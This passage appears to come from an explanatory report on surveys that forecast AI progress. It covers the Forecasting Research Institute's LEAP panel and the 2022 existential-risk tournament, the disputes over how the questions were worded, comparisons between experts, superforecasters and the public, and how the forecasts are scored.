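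In the tournament, the median specialist gave extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. This sixfold gap is far smaller than the gap between the two question formats. Specialists had already thought about the risk and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities, so the format would probably affect both groups less than it affected the public. But even an effect a thousandth as large would change their answers by a factor of 750. The size of the effect on these groups is unknown without a similar test.

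Most forecasts of near-term AI capabilities are well above 1 per cent, where people are used to percentages, so there is no reason to expect errors of this size in them. The problem arises when somebody calls a capability implausible. One respondent may believe it has a 1 in 50 chance of arriving and another a 1 in 10 million chance, and both may write 2 per cent. The survey records them as agreeing, even though only the first thinks the capability may be worth preparing for. A median of a few per cent is therefore poor evidence that a group takes a possibility seriously.

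### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Wording also led to a dispute about LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey. One question in its first wave described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, and produce a short song as good as one from a major record label. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outdoes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

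In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued that even the slow scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents who expected much less progress had no option that matched their view. Bouchard worried that this would push their answers towards faster progress, because labelling the lowest option "slow" suggests that it is the least a sensible person could expect.

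In a comment on a later article, Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000, and gave some outside evidence that the scenario was ambitious. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected the technology for a general-purpose household robot to take about another decade. But this evidence covers only robots, and the Metaculus question had extra conditions that the scenario lacked.

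Others thought the same scenario was unambitious. Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought most of the listed capabilities were already close to what AI could do in 2025. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, replied that some people considered even the slow scenario already achieved. In the report, Murphy and colleagues summarised the slow scenario as progress levelling off near current capabilities, with few improvements.

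Some readers thought the scenario described something close to the present, while others thought it described a revolution. They may have had different beliefs about what AI could do in 2025, but they may also have understood the text differently. If a scenario says that AI can book a holiday, readers can differ on whether that means it usually succeeds or almost never fails. They can also differ on whether the listed abilities are the complete set or samples from thousands. The survey did say that AI should be about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more, but Bouchard thinks people often overlook such conditions.

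Murphy defended the question by pointing out that it asked which scenario would match reality best. If AI stagnated, "slow" would still be the closest of the three, so every respondent had a suitable answer. This deals with the logical problem, but respondents could still take the scale as a hint about what to expect.

Tereick argued that the results showed no sign of a strong effect. If most panellists had considered the slow scenario nearly out of reach, they should have given it almost all the weight, but they gave it only 28 per cent. Bouchard replied that the low figure might result from the wording, and that a high figure could have been taken as proof that respondents had seen through the wording. A result is not evidence for a conclusion that every possible result would support. The only way to measure the effect is to give a random part of the panel another version of the question.

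Bouchard is right about that, but Tereick's argument has some force against the idea that most panellists secretly shared Bouchard's view. The labels would need an extraordinary influence to make someone who gives the slow scenario less than 1 chance in 1,000 put most of their weight on the two faster ones. A smaller effect of perhaps ten or twenty points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

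Bouchard also objected that the institute had reported predictions of how the panel would vote in 2030 as if they were probabilities. The institute corrected the mistake within weeks. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), by the blogger titotal, shows how much the two quantities can differ.

In Bouchard's example, someone gives an Icelandic volcano a 51 per cent chance of erupting by 2050, and has to predict what percentage of volcanologists will then say that it has erupted. Nearly all will say yes if it has, and nearly none if it hasn't. The best prediction depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the size of the error, the best answer is 100 per cent, because an eruption is slightly more likely than not. If they penalise the square of the error, as LEAP does, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible results, which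 is 51 per cent.

When predictions are scored by squared error, the best prediction of the vote equals the person's credence if the experts will all agree and be right. AI progress is much vaguer than an eruption, so the panel will probably be divided whatever happens. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. The expert's best prediction is about 34 per cent (0.23 × 80 + 0.77 × 20), well above their own credence.

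The same calculation can be used to infer a credence from the experts' average answer for "rapid", which was 23 per cent of the panel. If the experts expected the panel to split as just described, their answer would correspond to a credence of 5 per cent (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23). If they expected a unanimous and correct panel, it would correspond to 23 per cent. The experts weren't asked how they expected the panel to vote in each case, so we can't tell from the published figure which is closer to their actual credence.

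Respondents may also have misread the question. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread it and largely withdrew his earlier advice to Bouchard to treat the results as a reason to expect faster progress. If a superforecaster misread the question, members of the public probably did too, and some of the answers may well be ordinary probabilities after all.

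Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, told titotal that the institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, leaving no agreed way to score a direct forecast. The organisers can count votes, so they can reward accurate forecasts. Karger also argued that the question separates respondents' own opinions from what they expect of others, so a panellist who will call any outcome "rapid" can still make a useful prediction about how everyone else will vote.

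titotal accepted the need for questions with a score, but replied that a single number can't separate the two things. One person may predict that half the panel will choose "rapid" because they think rapid progress is 50 per cent likely and the panel will recognise it. Another may predict the same because they think the panel votes at random. titotal's solution is to ask for the probability of each scenario as well, even though nobody can score it.

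Karger also thought critics were exaggerating the importance of one question, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. That seems fair, as the error affected one of 18 questions, and most of the others ask about measurable quantities such as electricity use. But the affected question was one of the few about AI progress in general, so people looking for a single number were likely to quote it.

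### A starting figure that was too low

A clear question can still mislead respondents if it includes a wrong figure for the present. LEAP asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in future years, and told panellists that the share had recently been 2 per cent, a figure from an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1 per cent.

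The median expert forecast 18 per cent for 2030. That is nine times the figure panellists saw, which implies growth of around 44 per cent a year over about six years. The same forecast looks much less dramatic against the later estimate, because it is then a little more than a fourfold increase, or about 28 per cent a year.

The experts predicted that the share would be 4 per cent in 2025, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a forecasting-market question that reproduces LEAP's results. Panellists who had seen the 2 per cent figure were predicting that the share would double in a year. If 4.1 per cent is correct, the share had already reached their prediction before 2025 began.

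We can't correct the 2030 forecast without knowing how people arrived at it, which the forecast alone doesn't show. Those who had a final level in mind, perhaps because they had thought about which jobs suit AI, would still say 18 per cent. Those who expected the share to rise by 16 points would now say about 20 per cent, and those who expected it to multiply by nine would say 37 per cent.

Everyone on the panel saw the same incorrect figure of 2 per cent, including the members of the public, whose median forecast for 2030 was 10 per cent. The error can't by itself explain why experts forecast more than the public, but it could have affected the groups differently. An economist who knew the research might have ignored the figure, while someone who had never considered the matter would have had little else to base a forecast on.

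### Telling a mistaken present from a different view of the future

Two people's forecasts can differ because they disagree about the present, about the rate of change, or about both. Suppose Ruth, Omar and a third forecaster, Lena, predict the share of working hours that AI will assist in six years' time. Ruth wrongly believes that the share today is 2 per cent, and the others correctly believe that it is 4 per cent. Ruth and Omar expect it to grow by 30 per cent a year, and Lena expects 15 per cent:

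| | Believed share today | Expected growth per year | Forecast | Forecast after everyone learns that the share is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2% | 30% | 10% | 19% |
| Omar | 4% | 30% | 19% | 19% |
| Lena | 4% | 15% | 9% | 9% |

Ruth and Omar have the same view of the future, although their forecasts make Ruth seem to agree with Lena and Omar seem more optimistic than both. A single fact is enough to make Ruth's and Omar's forecasts agree. Lena already knew this fact, so it doesn't change hers. To change her mind, Omar would have to give her reasons to expect AI use to grow by 30 per cent a year rather than 15.

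A mistake about what AI can do now is especially serious when the question is about a threshold, because AI may already have crossed it. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters when AI would reach a certain level on a virology test. The median respondent gave a date after 2030, but testing found that AI had reached that level by the time the respondents answered or very soon after.

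Respondents who expected rapid progress could still have made this error, giving a date in the 2030s because they believed AI was far below the threshold. Others could have known roughly what current systems scored and expected scores to stall just short of the threshold. Even careful respondents could have been wrong, since a new system may reach a level before anyone has tested it and published the result. Whatever the reason for the error, people who rely on such a forecast to decide when to prepare will be too late.

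Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking respondents what they think AI can do now before asking about the future. They can then show everyone the best available figure and let them revise their forecasts, as in the last column of the table. This makes the questionnaire longer. Murphy says that the institute tried versions of its scenario question with a section on current capabilities, but that adding to the burden on respondents introduces its own errors.

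## Panels that compare experts, superforecasters and the public

To find out whether two groups judge AI differently, a researcher has to ask both the same questions at the same time, with the same background information. Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, LEAP, allows this comparison because experts from four professions, superforecasters and members of the public all answer the same questions.

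### Who takes part in LEAP

Murphy and colleagues report the first three surveys, which had five or six questions each. To find experts, the organisers listed prominent computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies, and policy researchers at think tanks and similar institutions. About 11 per cent of the policy researchers listed completed at least one survey, compared with 8.5 per cent of the computer scientists and economists and 3.5 per cent of the AI company staff.

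Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The organisers also award prizes, using scoring rules under which people do best by stating what they believe. These prizes give people more reason to take care over a forecast for 2027 than over one for 2040, which may not resolve until long after the panel ends.

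Most members of the public panel had already taken part in demanding projects for the institute on an online research platform, so the panel is not a random sample of Americans. The organisers weight the panel's answers to match the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and party, but not in interest in AI. An earlier comparison of experts and non-experts, which Walsh ran in 2017, had a similar problem. According to Murphy and colleagues, its non-experts had already shown an interest in AI.

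Weighting never shifted an expert median by more than 0.38 standard deviations, and the typical shift was zero. However, the tests for differences between groups use unweighted answers, so the large number of respondents with ties to effective altruism could still affect their results.

### Where experts and the public differ

Experts' median forecasts for 2030 were higher than the public's for the share of working hours assisted by AI (18 per cent compared with 10) and for self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips (20 per cent compared with 12). Both questions are about how much people will use AI, so the gaps don't necessarily show that the public thinks AI will be less capable.

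Two groups with different medians can still overlap a lot. Murphy and colleagues measure this overlap with *Cliff's delta*. To calculate it, you compare every member of one group with every member of the other. You count the pairs in which the first group's member gave the higher number, subtract the pairs in which the second group's member did, and divide by the total number of pairs. Suppose three experts forecast 10, 18 and 30 per cent, and three members of the public forecast 5, 10 and 20 per cent. The expert's number is higher in six of the nine pairs, lower in two and tied in one, so delta is 4/9, or 0.44. Delta would be 1 if every expert gave a higher number than every member of the public, and 0 if neither group tended to give higher numbers.

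Delta was 0.29 for working hours and 0.26 for self-driving cars. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would have the higher forecast for self-driving cars about 63 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Across all the forecasts that clearly measure AI progress, delta was 0.16. Murphy and colleagues describe this as the expert being "16% more likely" to predict faster progress than chance would suggest, but the 16% is the difference between two shares: the expert predicts faster progress in about 58 per cent of pairs and the member of the public in about 42 per cent. Guessing from one forecast which group somebody belonged to would therefore be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

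A large gap in a quantity can also correspond to a small gap in time, as in the growth experiments. Self-driving cars provided 0.27 per cent of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. One expert with a high forecast pointed out that Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, was more than doubling every year. If the self-driving share doubled every year, it would reach about 17 per cent after six years, close to the experts' median. At that rate, the share would grow from 12 to 20 per cent in about nine months. The public may therefore expect almost the same growth as the experts, slightly later.

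In 68 forecasts, counting each date and percentile separately, it was clear whether a higher or lower number meant more AI progress. The public predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of them and significantly more in 21 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly in only 9 per cent, partly because quite small differences can be statistically significant with 1,400 members of the public on the panel.

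One of the exceptions was a LEAP question about what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. For 2027, the public's median was 2.5 per cent and the experts' was 1.6 per cent. The medians for 2030 did not differ significantly, but for 2040 the experts' median was 25 per cent and the public's was 15 per cent. Some experts with low forecasts explained that a drug usually takes more than ten years to get approved, so hardly any AI-discovered drugs could be on sale by 2027. If much of the public didn't know this, the experts' knowledge made the experts more sceptical about the near future, although they expected more from AI in the long run.

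Murphy and colleagues tested whether the public gives lower forecasts on most other questions because people put in less effort or misunderstand the questions. They divided 832 members of the public into a more accurate and a less accurate group of equal size, using 24 short-term forecasts each person had made in an earlier project on subjects such as temperatures and share prices. On AI, the two groups were indistinguishable in half of the 68 forecasts. The more accurate group predicted less progress in 28 per cent and more in 22 per cent. If carelessness caused the gap between experts and the public, the more accurate group should have been consistently closer to the experts, but it wasn't. This doesn't rule out a difference in knowledge, because someone can be good at predicting share prices and know little about AI.

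### Superforecasters are not always more cautious

In LEAP's first three surveys, superforecasters predicted significantly less progress than experts in 26 per cent of the forecasts and more in only 4 per cent. The remaining 69 per cent showed no significant difference, but with only 60 superforecasters, LEAP would miss many moderate ones. The order of the three groups also depends on the question. The first two rows below come from the 2025 surveys, and the last comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026:

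| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of doing eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Superforecasters were the most sceptical group about self-driving cars and the least sceptical about drugs and software, so general caution about AI cannot explain all their answers. In the 2026 survey, they also gave a slightly earlier median year than experts (2047 rather than 2050) for when most LEAP panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

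The software question is the most relevant of the three to capabilities. It concerns an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the best time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. All three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, but their median dates for reaching eight hours were up to nine years apart.

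The experts' median answers to the two questions imply an odd slowdown. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours, their median for the end of 2026, takes 1.18 doublings in about eight months. Growth from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.23 doublings, but their median date for that was in 2030, more than three years later. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown, with the last 1.2 doublings taking between one and two years. The public's medians imply that the last 1.4 doublings would take more than ten years.

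Many panellists may have expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. They may also have thought in hours instead of doublings, which would make eight hours seem much further from three than it is. Or the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people, so that no individual held both views. The institute could check this by comparing each panellist's two answers, then asking those who expected a slowdown what would cause it.

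### Economists and people from the AI industry

Murphy and colleagues found little support in LEAP for the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress and that people who work for AI companies are enthusiastic. They compared each pair of the four expert professions on each of the 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent, showed a statistically significant difference.

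A test at the usual 5 per cent threshold should find a "significant" difference about one time in twenty even when none exists. That would produce about 20 significant results in 408 comparisons, so Murphy and colleagues describe 32 as similar to what we would expect from chance. The comparisons are far from independent, since the same people answered every question, and someone with a high forecast for 2030 usually has a high one for 2040 too. Chance differences in who joined the panel could therefore create several significant results at once. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be surprisingly high, about 2.6 standard deviations above 20, but because they are not, it is not good evidence of real differences between professions.

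It doesn't prove that they agree, either. The groups are small, so the test has low *statistical power*, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size. With only 68 economists and 76 people from industry, delta has to reach about 0.19 to be significant. If the true delta between these groups were 0.16, the same as between experts and the public, the test would detect it less than 40 per cent of the time. The actual chance is even lower because not everyone answered every survey.

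The low number of significant results makes large, widespread differences unlikely. If every pair of professions had a true delta of 0.16 on every forecast, about 150 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant. But if the true delta were 0.10 between economists and people from industry, and zero between all other pairs, we would expect about 29 significant results. Murphy and colleagues found 32, so the stereotype could be slightly true.

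LEAP is also a weak test of beliefs at the leading AI companies. Of its 76 respondents from industry, only 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if those 20 expected much faster progress than everyone else, combining their answers with those of the other 56 could hide the difference. The response rate in industry was also low, and those who replied may have been unusually willing to have their forecasts checked.

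### Disagreement among individuals

Experts in the same profession can disagree widely. The middle half of experts forecast that self-driving cars would make 10 to 40 per cent of ride-hailing trips in 2030. The range was 5 to 29 per cent for the public and 3 to 25 per cent for superforecasters. An expert at the lower quartile expected a smaller share than the median member of the public did.

Disagreement between experts accounts for 51 per cent of the variation in their forecasts, and uncertainty within each forecast accounts for the rest. Murphy and colleagues calculated this by fitting a probability distribution to each expert's quantiles, mixing the distributions and splitting the variance of the mixture into these two parts. Suppose Ruth's forecast of the share of working hours that AI will assist is centred on 10 per cent and Omar's on 26 per cent, each with a standard deviation of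 8 percentage points. Both centres are 8 points from their average of 18 per cent, so the variance between the forecasts is 8², or 64. The variance within each forecast is also 64, so disagreement and uncertainty each account for half of the variation.

The 51 per cent covers all disagreement between individual experts, whatever its cause, so it doesn't measure how much background matters. The comparisons between professions suggest that profession accounts for little of it. The split also depends on the shapes the researchers assumed for people's probability distributions, especially for extreme outcomes that the quantiles don't cover.

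For AI-assisted working hours, disagreement accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47 per cent in those for 2030. Because the total variation also grew, the standard deviation due to disagreement rose from about 3 points to about 15. We would expect this if people start from similar facts but believe in different rates of growth. But disagreement's share didn't rise on every question. For self-driving cars it was 47 per cent for both 2027 and 2030, and for AI-discovered drugs it fell from 59 per cent for 2030 to 52 per cent for 2040.

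Members of the public gave narrower ranges, relative to how much they disagreed with one another, than experts did. Their own uncertainty accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in their forecasts, compared with 49 per cent for experts. They may have been overconfident, or not have thought much about the ranges. Once enough questions have resolved, accuracy scores will show which explanation is right.

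Experts' written explanations offer some clues to why they disagree, if profession doesn't account for it. Experts with low forecasts for self-driving cars often mentioned that companies had promised them too early before. Those with high forecasts pointed to the rapid growth of existing services. These are different reference classes, like Ruth's list of promised technologies and Omar's list of rising benchmarks. On the general speed of AI progress, one expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another thought that progress over roughly the same period had been immense and did justify expecting it.

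Explanations like these show how people justify their forecasts, but not necessarily how they arrived at them. Someone who already expected slow progress might look for broken promises to support that view. A researcher could test whether the reference class affects forecasts by showing a random half of the panel the record of past promises and the other half recent growth figures, then comparing the two groups' forecasts.

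### Beliefs about AI and beliefs about the economy

Economists may have a reputation for doubting AI because people mistake their views about the economy for views about the technology. Karger and colleagues separated the two in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample contained 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy (whom they call "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only 3 per cent of those invited finished it.

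Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, much like those in LEAP's disputed question. They estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one closest to reality. On average, economists gave 38.6 per cent to slow progress, 47.4 per cent to moderate and 14.0 per cent to rapid. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6 per cent and the public gave it 18.1 per cent. Economists therefore don't stand out as sceptics about capabilities. The AI experts disagreed among themselves about the slow scenario more than any other group did, and the middle half of them gave it between 16.5 and 60 per cent.

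The public gave the rapid scenario more weight than economists did, although LEAP's public usually expected less progress than its experts. Members of the public divided their probability more evenly among the three scenarios, as people might if they were unsure which was most likely. Someone with no opinion would give each scenario about a third. The public's high average for the rapid scenario is therefore partly a sign of having no firm view, and doesn't show that the public expects rapid progress.

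Respondents also forecast the economy, both overall and on the assumption that a particular scenario came true. Here are the median forecasts of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) in the late 2040s:

| Group | Overall forecast | Forecast assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
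| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Economists' and AI experts' overall forecasts are only half a point apart, but the gap widens to 1.8 points when they assume rapid AI progress. So the two groups might agree that AI would soon surpass humans at most tasks and still disagree about what would happen next. The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

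Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the economics accounted for more of the variance in experts' long-run forecasts than disagreement about whether highly capable AI will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about AI capabilities. Some published forecasts fit his view, because economists who predict small effects usually assume much less capable AI than those who predict explosive growth.

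As a simplified example, suppose Ruth and Omar agree that growth will be 3.5 per cent if AI progress is rapid and 2.4 per cent otherwise. Ruth gives rapid progress a 7 per cent chance and Omar gives it 20 per cent, the lower and upper quartiles of the economists' answers. Ruth's expected growth is 2.48 per cent and Omar's is 2.62 per cent, so their disagreement about rapid progress separates their growth forecasts by only 0.14 percentage points.

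Now suppose that both give rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and still expect growth of 2.4 per cent otherwise. If AI progress is rapid, Ruth expects growth of 2.5 per cent and Omar expects 6 per cent. Overall, Ruth expects 2.41 per cent and Omar 2.90 per cent, so their forecasts differ by 0.49 percentage points because they disagree about the economics. Most people gave the rapid scenario a low probability, which limits how much their disagreement about that probability can affect a growth forecast.

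The result is limited because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for about 2050. Two people can agree that progress will be moderate until 2030 but disagree about whether AI will surpass humans in 2035 or never. They would then give different growth forecasts for 2050 under the moderate scenario, and their disagreement about AI capabilities would be counted as disagreement about the economy. Cunningham could therefore still be partly right. A future survey could test this by describing scenarios for AI in 2050 as well as 2030.

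The survey is still a good reason not to infer someone's views on AI capabilities from their forecast of growth or jobs. An economist who calls 10 per cent annual growth implausible may believe that AI will write software better than any human.

### Attitudes to AI and experience of using it

People's hopes and fears about AI may also affect what they think it will be able to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, panellists predicted how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years:

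| Prediction | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Superforecasters were the most positive about AI overall and expected the fastest progress on software tasks, followed on both by experts and then the public. Perhaps people who dislike AI are reluctant to believe it will improve, or perhaps people who expect little of AI see little benefit in it. Three groups are too few to establish even a correlation between the two attitudes. The institute could test this better with the data on individuals, by checking whether people within each group who expect more harm also give later dates.

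Experts expected more progress than the public did, but this doesn't seem to be simply enthusiasm, because they were also slightly more likely to think AI would damage relationships. In the earlier surveys, researchers educated in Asia similarly expected AI sooner and gave higher chances to both an extremely good outcome and human extinction.

Most opinion polls can't show how attitudes relate to forecasts. Murphy and colleagues point out that in a 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center asked people what effects they expected AI to have over the next twenty years but didn't ask for forecasts that anyone could check later. Someone who says that AI will have a "large" effect may be thinking of better search engines or of mass unemployment. LEAP's questions are more useful because they specify what has to happen for a forecast to be correct.

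Experience of using AI may also influence these judgements. People who use AI every day know more about what it can do, so they may start from a more accurate baseline. They also see it fail more often, so they wouldn't necessarily expect faster progress.

AI users are hard to define, however. Murphy and colleagues cite one survey in which fewer than half of Americans said they used AI products, and another which found that 99 per cent used tools containing AI every week, such as navigation apps and streaming services. A comparison of users and non-users would depend heavily on the definition, because getting directions from an app teaches someone nothing about whether AI can write software.

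Even with a good definition, comparing users with non-users wouldn't show how using AI affects people's beliefs. People who think AI will be important have more reason to try it, so users might expect more progress than non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind. A researcher could avoid this problem by giving a random half of the participants several weeks' access to a leading AI system, along with tasks from their own work, and then comparing the two halves' forecasts. This would be a better test than asking people how often they use AI, but it would cost much more.

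### Whether people think their own work is special

People may find it particularly implausible that AI could do their own job. AI researchers placed computing and mathematics jobs among the last to become automatable, which hints at this, but their survey had no respondents from other professions for comparison.

Karger and colleagues' survey provides a rough comparison between groups. Business and analytical ("white-collar") workers made up about 20 per cent of the US labour force in 2025. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expected this share to stay about the same until 2050, while AI experts expected it to fall to 18 per cent and superforecasters to 16 per cent. AI experts mostly have white-collar jobs too, so a wish to protect jobs like their own does not easily explain the economists' forecast. The economists also expected the strongest growth until 2030 in personal services, care,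 health and the armed forces.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are better evidence than forecasts of employment, which can't settle the question because a job can become easier to automate without becoming rarer. If AI let an accountant do twice as much work, lower prices might lead firms to buy more than twice as much accounting, and the number of accountants would rise.

The LEAP survey asked superforecasters when AI would outperform them at forecasting. If the institute was right to call them "bullish", they don't seem to consider their own skill especially hard to automate. But Good Judgment objected to that word and thought the institute's full report was much more nuanced than its summary.

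Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters, so it would benefit if customers believed that the best forecasts need people as well as AI. This commercial interest is a reason to check its claim against the full report, but not to dismiss it, since summaries can be exaggerated and Good Judgment knows these forecasters well. The institute also has an interest, because a striking result attracts more attention to its survey. Good Judgment's objection is the company's own view, and the superforecasters' individual answers are better evidence of what they think about their work.

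A better test would ask people in many professions when AI will be able to do each profession's work, including their own. If accountants gave later dates for accountancy than everyone else did, surgeons gave later dates for surgery, and so on, people would be treating their own work as special. They might still be right, because an accountant knows about difficult parts of the job that outsiders never see. To distinguish knowledge from pride, researchers would have to wait and compare both sets of dates with when AI became able to do the work.

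## Forecasts checked against what happened

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 questions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Since then, new AI systems have surpassed several LEAP forecasts, and a laboratory trial has tested predictions of how much AI would help beginners. Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks but overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory.

### What two groups expected of AI in 2022

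The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts, went through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Despite these rewards, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much. Sources disagree on the size of each group. A post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

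A difference of nine people matters little, but the number of specialists who answered each question matters a lot. According to Hadshar, only five domain experts estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Their median of 9 per cent is therefore one person's answer. The median among about thirty superforecasters was 1 per cent.

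It is also unclear how much the specialists knew about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so he may have missed some. He also recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

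Three of the resolved AI questions were about benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group gave to what happened:

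| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

For a test score, the figure is presumably the chance that AI would score at least as high as it did. If so, the QuALITY score hardly surprised the experts, since it was only a little above their median.

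The superforecasters' low figures may be partly due to an outdated baseline. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared some of the tournament's forecasts with others he had commissioned or made himself. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 per cent. But in July 2022, about when those forecasts were due, the model Minerva had raised the record from 7 to 50 per cent. Someone who hadn't heard of Minerva would have thought 55 per cent an enormous advance, when it was only 5 points above the new record. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

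The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament but stayed below the experts, whose median for MATH was now 80 per cent. In August 2023, with the 2024 results still unknown, Steinhardt used Metaculus forecasts in their place. Those forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30 per cent chance that it would exceed the experts'. The chance of exceeding a 95th percentile should be 5 per cent, so both groups seemed overconfident, the superforecasters more so.

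Steinhardt had formed the opposite impression of experts a year earlier. The forecasters he had commissioned predicted that the best MATH score in mid-2022 would be 12.7 per cent. It was 50.3 per cent, and he thought that AI experts had underestimated progress even more. But he based that impression on informal conversations, while the tournament's experts wrote down probabilities and could win money. He suspects that experts forecast better when they make this effort, though those who volunteer to have their forecasts checked may also be better informed than other experts.

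The groups also disagreed less about later results. Astral Codex Ten quotes a finding of "little or no separation" between their forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030. The superforecasters may have expected AI to reach similar scores a few years later than the experts did. However, scores can't go above 100 per cent, so two people who both expect high scores by 2030 will give similar forecasts even if their views of AI are very different.

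The rules for what counted as a score also mattered. In mid-2023 the best MATH result that Steinhardt accepted was 69.6 per cent. Soon after, GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3 per cent. Some readers argued about whether this should count, and one pointed out that the question's designers had assumed no calculators, because a short program can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer. Two forecasters who expected the same AI systems could therefore have differed by about 15 points because they read the rules differently.

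### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

The squared-difference rule used earlier to score Ruth and Omar is called the *Brier score*. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

Under both rules, you get the best expected score by reporting your actual credence. If your credence is p and you report f, your expected Brier score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on f, and the first is smallest when f = p.

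Here are the scores for the Olympiad forecasts, along with those of someone who simply said 50 per cent:

| Forecast | Brier, gold | Log, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

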